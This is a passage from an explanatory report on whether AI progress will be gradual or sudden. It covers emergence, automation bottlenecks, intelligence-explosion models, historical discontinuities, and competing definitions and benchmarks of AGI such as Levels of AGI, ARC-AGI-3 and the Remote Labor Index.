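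Stronger evidence comes from training the same model many times. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) did this with small models trained on addition, changing only the random seed, which sets such things as the network's starting values. It measured each model's error on its worst-predicted token, a continuous score with no pass mark. The results still fell into separate clusters of good and bad runs. The share of successful runs might therefore rise smoothly with size even if each model either learns the skill or doesn't. A company that can afford to train only one large model of each size would see a jump.

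*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found that several continuous measures of a model's output, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, concludes that the choice of metric explains only some reported jumps, because researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous scores and inside networks during single training runs. According to the review, researchers have not yet worked out how to tell which changes in behaviour reflect a real change in the mechanism.

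Networks can apparently reorganise themselves suddenly, as the threshold view requires. But the clearest cases involve narrow skills such as addition, whereas the threshold view predicts that many unrelated abilities will jump at once. The supposedly emergent abilities may also have a less dramatic explanation. Lu and colleagues, quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), attribute them to a combination of memory, knowledge of language and learning from examples in the prompt, all of which can improve gradually.

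A jump in performance that comes from how a task is scored can matter as much to users as one that comes from a change inside the network. A mathematical proof with one false step is invalid, and a payment to the wrong account has failed even if every other detail is right. For such tasks, pass-or-fail scoring measures what users care about, and smoother scores are useful mainly for predicting when the pass rate will rise.

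### Work that still needs people

If a research project takes 100 hours and AI does 90 hours' worth of the work instantly, people still need 10 hours for the rest. The project goes ten times as fast, and making the AI better at its part can't speed it up further. If a is the share of the work that AI can do, the greatest possible speedup is 1/(1 − a).

| Share automated | Human hours left out of 100 | Greatest speedup |
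|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 2 times |
| 80% | 20 | 5 times |
| 90% | 10 | 10 times |
| 99% | 1 | 100 times |
| 100% | 0 | no cap from human work |

Automating the first 90% of the work speeds it up by a factor of ten, and automating the next 9% speeds it up by another factor of ten. If the automated share rises by ten points a year, most of the speedup comes at the end. Until then, faster machines make little difference. With 90% of the work automated, machines 100 times as fast as people give a speedup of 9.2, and infinitely fast ones give 10. Even when all the work is automated, computing and physical experiments take time.

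These caps assume that doing more of one task cannot make up for doing less of another. Economists measure how much one task can substitute for another with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is 0 when no substitution is possible. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models AI research with a fixed number of human researchers, who concentrate on whatever AI cannot yet do. The greatest possible speedup in this model is (1/(1 − a)) raised to the power 1/(1 − σ), which gives the figures in the table when σ = 0. With σ = 0.61, his baseline, the cap rises from 10 to about 370 at 90% automation, and from 100 to more than 130,000 at 99%. Reaching either cap would take unlimited computing power. Published estimates of how easily computing power can replace researchers range from not at all to fairly easily, so nobody knows how much the need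 for human researchers would limit the speedup.

Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply similar reasoning to the whole economy in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They call essential tasks "weak links" because the scarcest one limits total output. If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a share s of GDP, and nothing else changed, GDP would be multiplied by (1/(1 − s)) raised to the power σ/(1 − σ). Software is about 2% of US GDP, so with σ = 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise GDP by only about 2%. Cognitive work that someone could do remotely on a computer accounts for perhaps a third of GDP. With σ = 0.3, the value they prefer, automating all of it would raise GDP by less than a fifth.

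The second result is surprisingly small, partly because the calculation does not move the displaced workers into other jobs. It also depends heavily on σ. The gain is 50% when σ is 0.5, but GDP more than triples when σ is 0.75. History still supports the general idea. Jones points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers invert matrices quickly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert. A desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, yet its user is not 100 million times as productive.

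Jones and Tonetti also simulate what happens as machines take over more tasks, including the production of new ideas. If AI continues the pace of automation in US business since 1950, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than they would be with constant growth. In a second scenario, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income only means that the model no longer describes a real economy. Even in this scenario, the explosion takes decades because the last weak links slow growth.

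Jones and Tonetti ran the slower scenario twice, once with every task eventually automated and once with 3% of tasks permanently reserved for people. In the first case growth eventually explodes, and in the second it ends up at about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people themselves improve. The two paths look the same for the first 75 years, so forecasters can't tell from a smooth record of growth which of these futures we are in.

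Weak links delay benefits more than they delay harm. Jones notes that breaking one link can be enough to break a chain, so an AI that was superhuman only at software could let someone attack the financial system long before it could run a bank.

### AI that speeds up AI research

AI can do AI research, so better AI may make AI improve faster. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good wrote that a machine able to design better machines would unquestionably lead to an "intelligence explosion". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) disputes that this is certain, because researchers find the easy improvements first and each new one takes more work. Progress accelerates only if AI researchers multiply or improve faster than the problems get harder.

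Eth and Davidson (2025) express this condition with one number, r, which Tadepalli also uses. r is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research ever done doubles. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Each doubling of total research takes twice as much work as the one before, but efficiency has also risen by a factor of 2^r, so the same chips do 2^r times as much research per year. Each doubling therefore takes 2/2^r times as long as the previous one.

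| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 year | 1.15 | 1.32 | 1.52 |
| 1 | 1 year | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 1 year | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 1 year | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

Progress slows when r is below 1, but when r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. At r = 1.2, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight years. Physical limits would stop any real process before then, but a great deal of progress could happen first. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) gives a roughly 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one.

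This is a real threshold, but it is in the research process rather than the machine's mind. Someone who thinks intelligence is entirely a matter of degree can still expect progress to behave very differently at r = 1.1 than at r = 0.9. This threshold also differs from the jump Ruthenis expects, because each step is only slightly faster than the last.

The available estimates of r are close to 1. Tadepalli lists central values from 0.83, for chess programs, to 1.89, for language models, while Eth and Davidson give a range of 1 to 4. Tadepalli's own estimate divides the growth rate of efficiency (0.92 a year on a logarithmic scale) by that of research staff (0.86), which gives 1.07. Its 95% range, 0.45 to 2.52, includes values below and above 1, so the data do not show whether progress would accelerate or fade.

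Tadepalli also thinks r leaves something out. In a model with only one kind of research input, enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli considers this implausible and adds a second condition, that the share of research tasks only people can do must shrink fast enough. If AI gets cheaper without learning new tasks, the tasks left to people limit how fast research can go. If it learns new tasks but doesn't get cheaper, the same chips have to be spread over more work, and research soon stops speeding up. Both conditions can hold even if some tasks always need people, provided their share keeps falling quickly.

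To estimate how fast the human share is falling, he assumes that a model can do every research task up to its time horizon and none beyond it. From the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, he calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. With his central estimates, that is comfortably fast enough. He then draws the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, and both conditions hold in 49% of the draws. He says the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the input ranges to cover published estimates that are poor. The more robust result is that efficiency is the tighter constraint in 80% of the draws.

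Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on Epoch's capability index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. (A point is a small gain, because the published index has much finer units than the 2025 version.) Their rough estimate is that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since coding agents appeared, though this figure is rising. By this estimate, AI already speeds up AI research, but not enough for the acceleration to sustain itself.

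Even if the condition held for a while, the acceleration might not last. If training a model requires two stages that cost the same, making one of them free only halves the total cost, and further progress depends on the other. Some improvements also have a limit. A program that uses its chips at 50% efficiency can at most double its speed by using them better. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to bring "growth spurts", which end when progress reaches a part of the process that AI doesn't help with.

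Computing power is another possible limit. Tadepalli counts the computing power needed to run AI researchers, but not what they need for experiments and for training new models. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows that an explosion also requires that research labour can substitute for computing power. If every new idea needs a large experiment, even a million AI researchers will spend most of their time waiting for the computing power to run them.

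An acceleration could also be narrow. AI might become extremely good at making AI programs more efficient, a task where a computer can quickly check the result, without getting much better at work that is hard to check. Cunningham and colleagues show that ability at the easily checked work is enough for the feedback loop. AI research could then accelerate explosively with modest effects on the economy, and the resulting system's abilities would be even more uneven than those of present systems.

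### How often technologies jump

Sudden leaps are rare in the history of technology, which is one reason to doubt all this. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures a discontinuity by how many years of progress, at the earlier rate, arrive at once. If a record has been rising by two units a year and then jumps from 600 to 800 in five years, that is 100 years of progress in five, or a 95-year discontinuity.

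AI Impacts looked at 38 technology trends and found ten events that clearly produced jumps equal to more than a century of progress at the previous rate. About a third of the trends had at least one such jump. The rate for technology in general is probably lower, because researchers chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* starts from a list of 50 technologies and estimates that about four had jumps that large, though its author suspects that is still too many. The AI Impacts trends averaged one such jump per thousand years, which implies about a 2% chance of one in a given trend over the next 20 years. Computer chess ratings from 1984 to 2018 had no jump equal to even ten years of progress.

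The size of a jump depends on the trend a researcher compares it with. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which puts it about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But the warships AI Impacts used for comparison were growing faster than exponentially, and on a curve that reflects this, the ship was only 11 to 13 years early. Nuclear weapons put the energy released per kilogram of explosive about 7,000 years ahead of its trend, yet AI Impacts found no clear jump in the energy released per dollar.

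Some of the ten events show how steady improvement can lead to a sudden record. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes how aircraft became faster and flew further year by year after 1903, but could not affect the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. When Alcock and Brown did so in 1919, they averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Intercontinental missiles are a more extreme case, because an unpowered missile has to travel at thousands of miles an hour to cross an ocean. Grace thinks anyone who watched both rockets and aircraft improve could have predicted the jump.

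AI may be in the same position as those early aircraft. Its abilities are uneven, so it may have little effect on employment in a job until its weakest ability is good enough, by which time the others would be superhuman. AI Impacts replies that something similar should happen whenever one technology replaces another, yet large jumps are rare. It also points out that employers need not replace a person all at once, since they can use the machine for the parts of the job it does well. This second reply is persuasive for office work, which people can divide up, but weaker for jobs such as driving a taxi, where a half-capable machine still needs a driver.

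A related argument is that software is easy to copy, so the first AGI would quickly become millions of AGIs. AI Impacts answers that the same is true of an audio player. A new version rarely causes a jump, because millions of copies of a slightly worse version are already in use. Copying therefore does not create a sudden improvement, though it can spread one.

AI Impacts observes that self-reinforcing processes are common but very rarely grow fast enough to dominate everything else. It said it would take the feedback argument more seriously if quantitative models suggested very fast growth. Tadepalli and Cunningham and colleagues have since built such models, with borderline results. These results are stronger evidence about AI than a general rate of sudden change that includes bridges and pyramids, but they do not overturn that rate.

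The historical rate also rules out less than it seems to. According to METR's figures, which Tadepalli uses, the length of software task that AI can complete has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, or grown almost sevenfold each year. To count as even a ten-year discontinuity, a new model would have to complete tasks more than 200 million times longer than the trend predicts. AI could therefore go from day-long tasks to year-long tasks without any jump that AI Impacts would record, and many people would still call the change sudden.

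### Whether AGI is a milestone

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the idea of a decisive moment for a different reason. In *AGI is not a milestone* (AI Snake Oil, 2025), they argue that a company's announcement of AGI would give businesses and governments no reason to act differently. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which made sense as a goal for the Manhattan Project because nobody could doubt whether it had exploded and its effects were immediate. They expect that people could doubt whether AGI had been reached, and that its effects would not be immediate.

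In their view, the effects would be slow because adoption also depends on useful products, trained staff and suitable laws. Electricity, computers and the internet all took decades to spread. Even the Industrial Revolution brought average growth of less than 3% a year, and was remarkable mainly for how long that growth lasted. Workers would also have time to move to tasks that machines had not yet taken over.

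Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is what people allow it to do. An AI system might know more than any medical researcher but could not take over the job unless society let it run experiments on patients. If AGI is defined as machines outperforming people at most paid work, then reaching it depends as much on what people allow machines to do as on what machines can do. No laboratory test could establish in advance that a system meets this definition, and Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people will be able to identify AGI only in retrospect.

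This argument is strongest where other people have to change what they do, and weaker for work whose result is useful as soon as someone checks it. The Riemann proof needed no new laws or retrained staff, and mathematicians could rely on it a day after its release. AI laboratories can also use a new model in their own research immediately, so slow adoption by hospitals or banks would not directly slow the feedback loop. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will speed up its own development without limit, but they accept that it might, and that this could cause some sudden effects. They want early warning systems for this risk, but point out that definitions of AGI do not track it, since a system could meet one without being able to improve itself, or the reverse.

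People who expect a sudden change need to show that research returns stay above the critical level when the supply of chips is fixed, and that the gains extend beyond tasks a computer can check. Cunningham and colleagues say the most helpful data would be how fast efficiency is rising inside AI companies, how those companies divide their research spending, and what share of technical advances AI produces. The companies could measure all of this, but little of it is public.

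Smooth trends can precede either gradual or sudden change, so they aren't enough to show that change will be gradual. People who expect gradual change also need to identify the tasks that will keep requiring people, and explain why machines will be slow to learn them or institutions slow to hand them over. Patient safety is a good reason to expect delay in medical trials, but a similar reason is harder to find for research done entirely on an AI company's own computers.

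## Defining human-level AI by mental abilities

Narayanan and Kapoor's point that no laboratory test could establish AGI applies to definitions based on paid work. A definition based on mental abilities, such as memory and reasoning, avoids that problem because researchers can test a system for those abilities before anyone employs it. Researchers still have to decide which abilities count and whom to compare the system with.

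Public claims about AGI often skip those decisions. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition or a test, and that no test of AGI is generally accepted. It also warns against crediting one system with the achievements of another. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, came from a stronger internal model, and Astra formalised and verified it.

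Researchers have proposed three kinds of definition for human-level AI. One sets a threshold that a system either meets or doesn't, another sets several levels, and the third gives a separate result for each ability.

### Levels of AGI

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI*, which Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues published in 2023, is a ladder. It grades a system's performance against people's:

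| Level | Standard of performance |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| Superhuman | Better than every person |

Each level has a narrow version and a general one, so AlphaGo can be near the top of the narrow scale without being on the general one. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, the framework placed leading language models at "Emerging AGI". No public system had reached "Competent AGI", the level the framework reserved for what most people had meant by AGI. Burnell and colleagues explain that the framework treats intelligence as continuous and multidimensional. Its levels are therefore cut-offs, like the temperature that counts as a fever, and do not imply that a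 system changes in kind when it crosses one.

A scale of AGI levels needs a rule for how many tasks a system must do well, because the rating of a system with uneven abilities depends on it. Suppose researchers test a system on ten tasks. It beats 99% of skilled adults on four of them, 92% on two, 55% on two and 10% on the last two. If a system must meet a level's standard on six tasks to earn that level, this one is an Expert AGI. If it must do so on eight, it is only Competent, and if on all ten, it is no higher than Emerging.

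The framework has five grades of performance but only two of breadth, narrow and general. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades breadth more finely. It treats generality as one of four dimensions, along with autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity, and combines the grades into an "agentic profile". A system that could handle any office document but not an unfamiliar game could then be placed between narrow and general.

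Their purpose is to help people govern AI. A profile suits that purpose well because a broad system that acts only on request raises different problems from a narrow one that acts by itself. But to put a date on human-level AI, a forecaster still has to choose a grade of generality and a standard of performance.

### A score from ten domains

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of factor analyses of human test scores. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities, each containing many narrow ones.

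Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten domains and gave each 10% of the total score to reward breadth. Their tests are specific tasks that anyone can try on a system by hand. One common-sense question is whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread.

| Domain (maximum 10 points) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
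| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The rows form a profile, the total is a single score, and a system becomes AGI at 100%. The weights don't affect whether a system reaches 100%, since that requires passing everything, but they greatly affect lower scores. Three of the ten domains concern memory. If they counted as one domain, and the resulting eight domains had equal weights, GPT-5 would score 65%. If general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted as one domain instead, it would score 47%. If the total were the score in the weakest domain, both models would get zero, because neither scored any points for storing long-term memories.

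GPT-5's total score of 57% is 30 points higher than GPT-4's. All of that gain came from seven domains, and the scores in the other three did not change. A straight line through the two totals reaches 100% in 2028 or 2029, but a straight line through the two scores for memory storage stays at zero. The 57% therefore does not mean that developers had done 57% of the work of building AGI.

The score also does not measure ability above the level of an educated adult. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, which covers arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus, so a model that proved the Riemann hypothesis would score no higher in mathematics. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this limit because they want to measure "human-level AI", not "economy-level AI", and they do not claim that the score predicts which jobs machines will take over. They also leave out physical abilities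 such as motor skills.

On the project's website, Hendrycks and colleagues list scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. GPT-5's score of 57% is therefore a poor guide to the models of late 2026, which can do much that GPT-5 could not.

The choice of domains has a weakness that the weights cannot fix. Factor analysis picks out only differences between people, so it will mostly miss abilities that nearly all adults have but a machine may lack, such as noticing that one has just made the same mistake three times.

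### Comparing systems with a sample of people

Burnell and colleagues, most of whose team works at Google DeepMind, argue that earlier measures, including the ten-domain score, cover too little of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with people. Their own framework, from March 2026, produces a profile. It also has ten parts, which they call faculties. Eight are basic:

- perception
- generation, which means producing speech, text, movements or computer actions
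- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, the ability to monitor and control one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and changing approach

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

The two lists only partly overlap. Hendrycks and colleagues give speed a tenth of the total, while Burnell and colleagues measure it separately because it depends partly on hardware. Burnell and colleagues also include metacognition, which is not one of Hendrycks and colleagues' domains. Both teams drew on decades of psychology, so their differences support Chilson and Schwitzgebel's claim that evaluators with equally sensible rules can reach different figures.

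To build a profile, researchers would first test a system on private tasks that it cannot have seen in training. They would then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The system's score for each faculty is the percentage of those adults it outperforms. Burnell and colleagues illustrate this with hypothetical systems, and say that existing benchmarks have large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, so researchers will need new tests before they can complete a profile.

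One of the hypothetical systems scores above the human median in all ten faculties. Few people would do so, though it may sound ordinary. If the faculties were unrelated, the chance that a random member of the sample was above the median in all of them would be (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in 1,000. If scores followed a normal distribution and every two faculties correlated at 0.5, the chance would be one in 11. Under the same assumptions, a system exactly at the median in every faculty would outperform only one person in 11 in all ten.

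In a still more demanding profile, the system scores at the 99th percentile in every faculty. Burnell and colleagues prefer this to requiring it to beat the best person in the sample, because that person's score is very uncertain. Even if a system reached the 99th percentile, they would want further evidence, since no practical sample includes the full range of human ability.

The framework measures what a system accomplishes, not how, so it cannot settle the dispute over the threshold view. Someone who shares Ruthenis's view could accept that a system was above the median in all ten faculties and still deny that it had the general mechanism.

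Burnell and colleagues also test a system together with its built-in tools, because companies often do not reveal how the parts fit together. They acknowledge the awkward result that the same model can count as more intelligent when it has better software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, try to test each ability separately, so that a system cannot make up for a weakness in one with a strength in another.

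### Efficiency in learning new skills

The AI researcher François Chollet rejects skill itself as the measure of intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that developers can buy almost any level of skill at a single task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, for tasks that a system learns to a given standard, his formula is

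intelligence = average over tasks of [difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)]

Difficulty here means how different the task is from what the system has already encountered. Suppose two programs start with knowledge equivalent to 20 games and learn an unfamiliar game to the same standard. One needs 20 more games and the other needs 200, for totals of 40 and 220, so the first program is 5.5 times as efficient. AlphaZero reached a superhuman standard at chess in hours, but it was not an efficient learner, because it played far more games in that time than a person could in a lifetime.

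Efficiency comes in degrees, so this definition fits the spectrum view. ARC Prize, an organisation that runs benchmarks based on Chollet's ideas, adds a threshold by defining AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

Its earlier benchmarks consist of visual puzzles. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, report that the best of 15,154 entries in the 2025 competition scored 24% on the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the next winner scored 91.25%.

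The newest benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things out. Scores rose quickly in 2026, but not in one step. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% and 0.18% for two leading models from that spring. ARC Prize also lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 30.16% for Claude Opus 5, both from July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one test set-up and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

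The set-ups differ in what information the model retains. In the standard one, it keeps only the notes it writes. The other, which ARC Prize calls the provider adapter, keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. The best standard run cost about $26,000, and the best adapter run about $19,000. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported in July that, with these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

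The choice of set-up can change which model is ahead. On ARC Prize's leaderboard, GPT-6.2 leads Claude Fable 5.2 by 100% to 97.72%. Faisal reports that Fable 5.2 leads by 81.2% to 70.3% in the standard set-up.

ARC Prize publishes both kinds of result. It uses the standard set-up to compare companies on equal terms, and believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. The adapter seems fairer for comparisons with people, because human players remember some of their thoughts from earlier moves without writing them down.

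To measure human efficiency, ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games and counted their actions. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after models could finish the games.

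Counting actions leaves out other factors that a definition based on efficiency might include. Chollet's formula accounts for prior knowledge, and Astra began the games with everything it had learned in training. Energy also matters if efficiency means using few resources. ARC Prize estimates that a person's brain uses about 0.067 cents' worth of electricity per game attempted.

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and said when it launched the benchmark that a full score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, while the real world is more complex and open-ended. The definition also covers every skill that a person can learn, and a benchmark tests only a few, so passing it cannot establish that a system is AGI, though failing it counts against the claim. Gary Marcus, a co-author of the ten-domain definition, agrees in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that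 success on the benchmark is not proof, and he expects many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

ARC Prize designs each new benchmark to measure whatever gap remains between AI and people. Faisal says the next one will test invention and should appear in early 2027. This approach is useful for research, but the latest benchmark will tend to show AI behind people until the designers run out of gaps. The forecast that AI would master ARC-AGI-3 has already come true, but ARC Prize has not yet run out of gaps, and that could take much longer.

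### Which people to compare AI with

These definitions also differ in their human standard:

| Definition | Comparison group |
|---|---|
| *Levels of AGI* | Skilled adults |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult |
| Burnell and colleagues | A representative sample of adults with at least upper secondary education |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Members of the public who completed the level in question |

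A standard can be harder to meet than its name suggests, depending on which people it is based on. ARC Prize's baseline for each level is the median number of actions among players who completed it. This excludes people who gave up, so on a difficult level the baseline reflects the performance of the better players.

Hendrycks and colleagues mean to compare AI with one educated person, not with the combined knowledge of all educated people. But their sample questions cover the shape of a sulphur tetrafluoride molecule, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the use of contrapposto in Greek sculpture. Most well-educated adults could answer some of these, though very few could answer all of them.

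The choice of comparison group can change the date of human-level AI by years. Suppose adults average 100 on some test, skilled adults average 115, both groups have a standard deviation of 15, and AI gains five points a year. AI would match the median skilled adult three years after it matched the median adult, and would take another seven years to reach the 99th percentile of skilled adults, at about 150. Two forecasters who agreed on all these numbers could give dates ten years apart if one used the median adult as the standard and the other used the 99th percentile of skilled adults.

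*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* calls such choices, which include the people, the tasks, and the conditions of access and effort, hidden parameters. The paper examined the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It checked this claim against several definitions, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim passed only under a definition based on task performance, and failed under *Levels of AGI*, the ten-domain score and Chollet's definition.

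*The Relativity of AGI*, which argues that "human-level" names no fixed property, puts the dependence on tasks into mathematical form. It measures a system's generality by its average performance over a distribution of tasks. For a finite list of tasks, this is

G = Σ p(τ) × Π(τ)

where p(τ) is the share of the distribution that task τ (tau) makes up, and Π(τ) is the system's performance on it within a fixed budget of time, data and computing power. Without the tasks, their shares, a measure of performance and a budget, G has no value. The paper concludes that an unqualified claim of AGI is undefined, which is different from being false. A representative sample of people would not remove the problem, because the researchers would still have to choose the tasks on which to compare them with a machine.

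The paper also proves that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution of tasks can stop a system from qualifying as AGI. Suppose the standard is success on 95% of tasks, and a system succeeds at everything except keeping track of objects. It passes if object tracking makes up 5% of the tasks and fails if it makes up 5.1%. This matters less for a system well above the standard, because when performance on each task is scored from 0 to 1, moving 1% of the weight from some tasks to others changes the average by at most 0.01.

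It also shows that no computer program can correctly decide, for every possible system, whether that system is AGI. This follows from a general theorem about what programs can determine about one another's behaviour. The theorem does not rule out judging a particular system, however. It also implies that no program can decide, for every other program, whether it ever prints the word "hello", yet programmers can usually answer that question about a particular program.

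## Defining human-level AI by the work it can do

Employers want to know which jobs a system can do, and they rarely need to know how it scores on memory or reasoning. Gubrud's 1997 definition already referred to work. The most widely quoted definition today, in OpenAI's charter, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

To check whether a system meets this definition, an evaluator has to make several choices that the charter leaves open:

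- What share of work is "most"?
- Which workers must the system outperform?
- How cheap and how reliable must it be?
- Does physical work count?
- Does "work" mean what people do today, or whatever they do after AI has taken over some of it?

Each choice can change the verdict on the same system, as results from tests of paid work show.

### What the Remote Labor Index counts

Most projects in the Remote Labor Index are jobs that a client once paid for. Mazeika and colleagues bought samples of past work, mainly from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork, who had worked an average of 2,341 hours there. The 240 projects include animations, floor plans, product designs and data analysis. Each consists of a brief, the files needed for the job and the professional's finished work. Half of the projects took the professional more than 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200.

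An AI agent receives a project's brief and files, works alone and hands in a result. Three people then compare the result with a professional's version. The project passes only if most of them judge that the agent's work is at least as good and that a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. There is no partial credit, so an almost finished animation fails.

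The best agent in the first round, Manus, passed on six projects. Many failures were basic. Some agents delivered eight seconds of video when the client had asked for eight minutes, and about 18% of all deliverables contained corrupted files.

| Date | Best agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
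| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Part of this rise comes from giving agents more time, software and feedback. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, explain that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. By mid-2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, agents had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional programs. A second agent also criticised each draft until it approved one or the budget ran out.

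But the models have improved a great deal too. The previous version, Fable 5.1, scored only 17.9%, according to the results table on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page. Pass-or-fail marking may make the improvement look more abrupt than it was, because many of Fable 5.1's projects could have been close to acceptable. When Mazeika and colleagues had evaluators compare agents with one another in 2025, newer models generally did better than older ones, even though nearly all their work failed.

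### Choices that OpenAI's definition leaves open

"Most" can mean just over half or nearly all. Fable 5.2 passed on about 99 of the 240 projects, so it would need 22 more for a bare majority and 129 more to reach 95%. An evaluator also has to decide whether to count projects, hours or money. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects in the first round, but those projects made up only 1.2% of the total price. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 tied at 2.1% of projects, but Sonnet's were worth about 50% more.

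The word "outperform" also causes difficulty, because an AI system that only equals a professional has not outperformed anyone. In GDPval, OpenAI's own test of valuable work, experts compare AI and human results on tasks from 44 occupations. Brand and Burnham report that in February 2026 the experts preferred the work of one version of GPT-5.2 on 50% of tasks and called 21% a tie. The model therefore did at least as well as the professionals on most tasks, but did not clearly outperform them on more than half.

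The sample of work matters even more. In the same month, the top score was 74% on GDPval, counting ties, and 4% on the Remote Labor Index. GDPval tasks mostly involve research and writing and take a professional about seven hours. Remote Labor Index projects take 29 hours on average and often need pictures, sound or 3D models, which AI systems handled less well than text. Someone could have concluded that AI was past the halfway mark or that it had barely started, depending on which benchmark they took as the sample of "economically valuable work".

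#### Which workers

The charter's word "humans" could mean an average person, an average member of the profession or the best specialist available. Definitions based on work usually compare AI with people who do the job for a living. This is a higher standard than matching any one person, because each project compares the AI system with a different specialist. No single freelancer could match all the architects, animators and sound engineers whose work is in the Remote Labor Index. Mazeika and colleagues draw this distinction between their test and the ten-domain score, which uses one well-educated person as its standard.

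A business might choose a lower standard. If it can't afford an animator, it will compare the AI system's video with what its own staff could make, or with having no video.

#### Cost and reliability

The charter doesn't mention cost, but HLMI, the milestone in surveys of AI researchers, requires machines to be cheaper than people. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argues that customers should look at the price per completed task. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* explains that an expensive model that succeeds on the first attempt may cost less per task than a cheap one that needs dozens of attempts.

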